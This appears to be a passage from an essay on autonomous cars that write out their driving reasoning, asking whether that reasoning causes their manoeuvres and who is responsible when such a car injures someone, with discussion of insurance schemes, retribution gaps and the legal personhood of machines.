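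They don't establish that the model brakes *because of* what it wrote. The path also depends directly on the images, so the sight of a cyclist could produce both the sentence about her and the braking, without the sentence affecting the braking. Rewarding the model when its reasoning matches its driving makes this harder to detect. Suryana and colleagues add that people labelled the training explanations after watching what a car had done, so the explanations didn't record how any model had reached its decision. Testers could edit the written reasoning, as they can with a language model's, and see whether the driving changes. But if they replaced the sentence about the cyclist with one about an empty road, even a car that used its reasoning would ideally not follow the false sentence completely, since it could still see the cyclist.

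Few of the reasons Nvidia describes are moral in more than a thin sense. The model is supposed to explain why a manoeuvre is safe and legal. "There is a cyclist ahead" is a morally relevant fact, but the explanation doesn't need to mention that she could die or that the passenger's hurry matters less. This training doesn't assess whether a manoeuvre divides risk fairly. A model could give an accurate explanation, such as "pass now because the gap is large enough", for a pass that was unfair to the cyclist.

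Language could still help at the roadside, because ordinary text presumably covers police officers, injured people and ambulances, and a model trained on it might connect them in a way that no traffic rule does. The amount of reasoning also matters. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model AdaThinkDrive writes out its reasoning only when needed, which saves computation. If such a model treats passing a cyclist as routine, it won't write out its reasoning for the kind of choice that cars make most often.

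### Who answers for a crash?

Suppose the car misjudges the gap and runs over the motorcyclist's leg. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap" in such cases. The developers may not seem fully responsible, because the car made the decision, but the car can't be responsible if it isn't an agent.

Formosa and Ryan think that law or convention can fill the gap. A government could make the manufacturer or owner legally responsible for whatever the car does. They also cite Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal that everyone who uses autonomous vehicles pay into a compulsory tax or insurance scheme. They draw a comparison with dog owners, who are responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them. Reiter and colleagues suggest that legislators consider special insurance or corporate liability, because current frameworks often don't make clear who is liable.

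Insurance would pay the motorcyclist's medical bills, but he might also want to see someone punished, and a levy on passengers won't satisfy that wish. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. Whether anyone deserves punishment here depends on what people knew and did. If managers released the car after tests showed that it misjudged gaps beside people on the ground, they are to blame. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame, as when a careful human driver hits someone who falls into the road.

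Calling the car a moral agent would change very little, and it wouldn't excuse managers who had ignored the tests. People may well blame the car anyway. Reiter and colleagues cite evidence that when harm by an AI system looks intentional, people often blame the system as well as its developers and the company. Some philosophers would treat such machines as legal persons, as the law treats corporations. But a corporation has money to compensate its victims, while a car would have only what its maker, owner or passengers put aside for it, so the same people would pay in the end. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* also points out that even if we can construct a theory on which robots are moral agents, that doesn't give us a practical reason to make them so.
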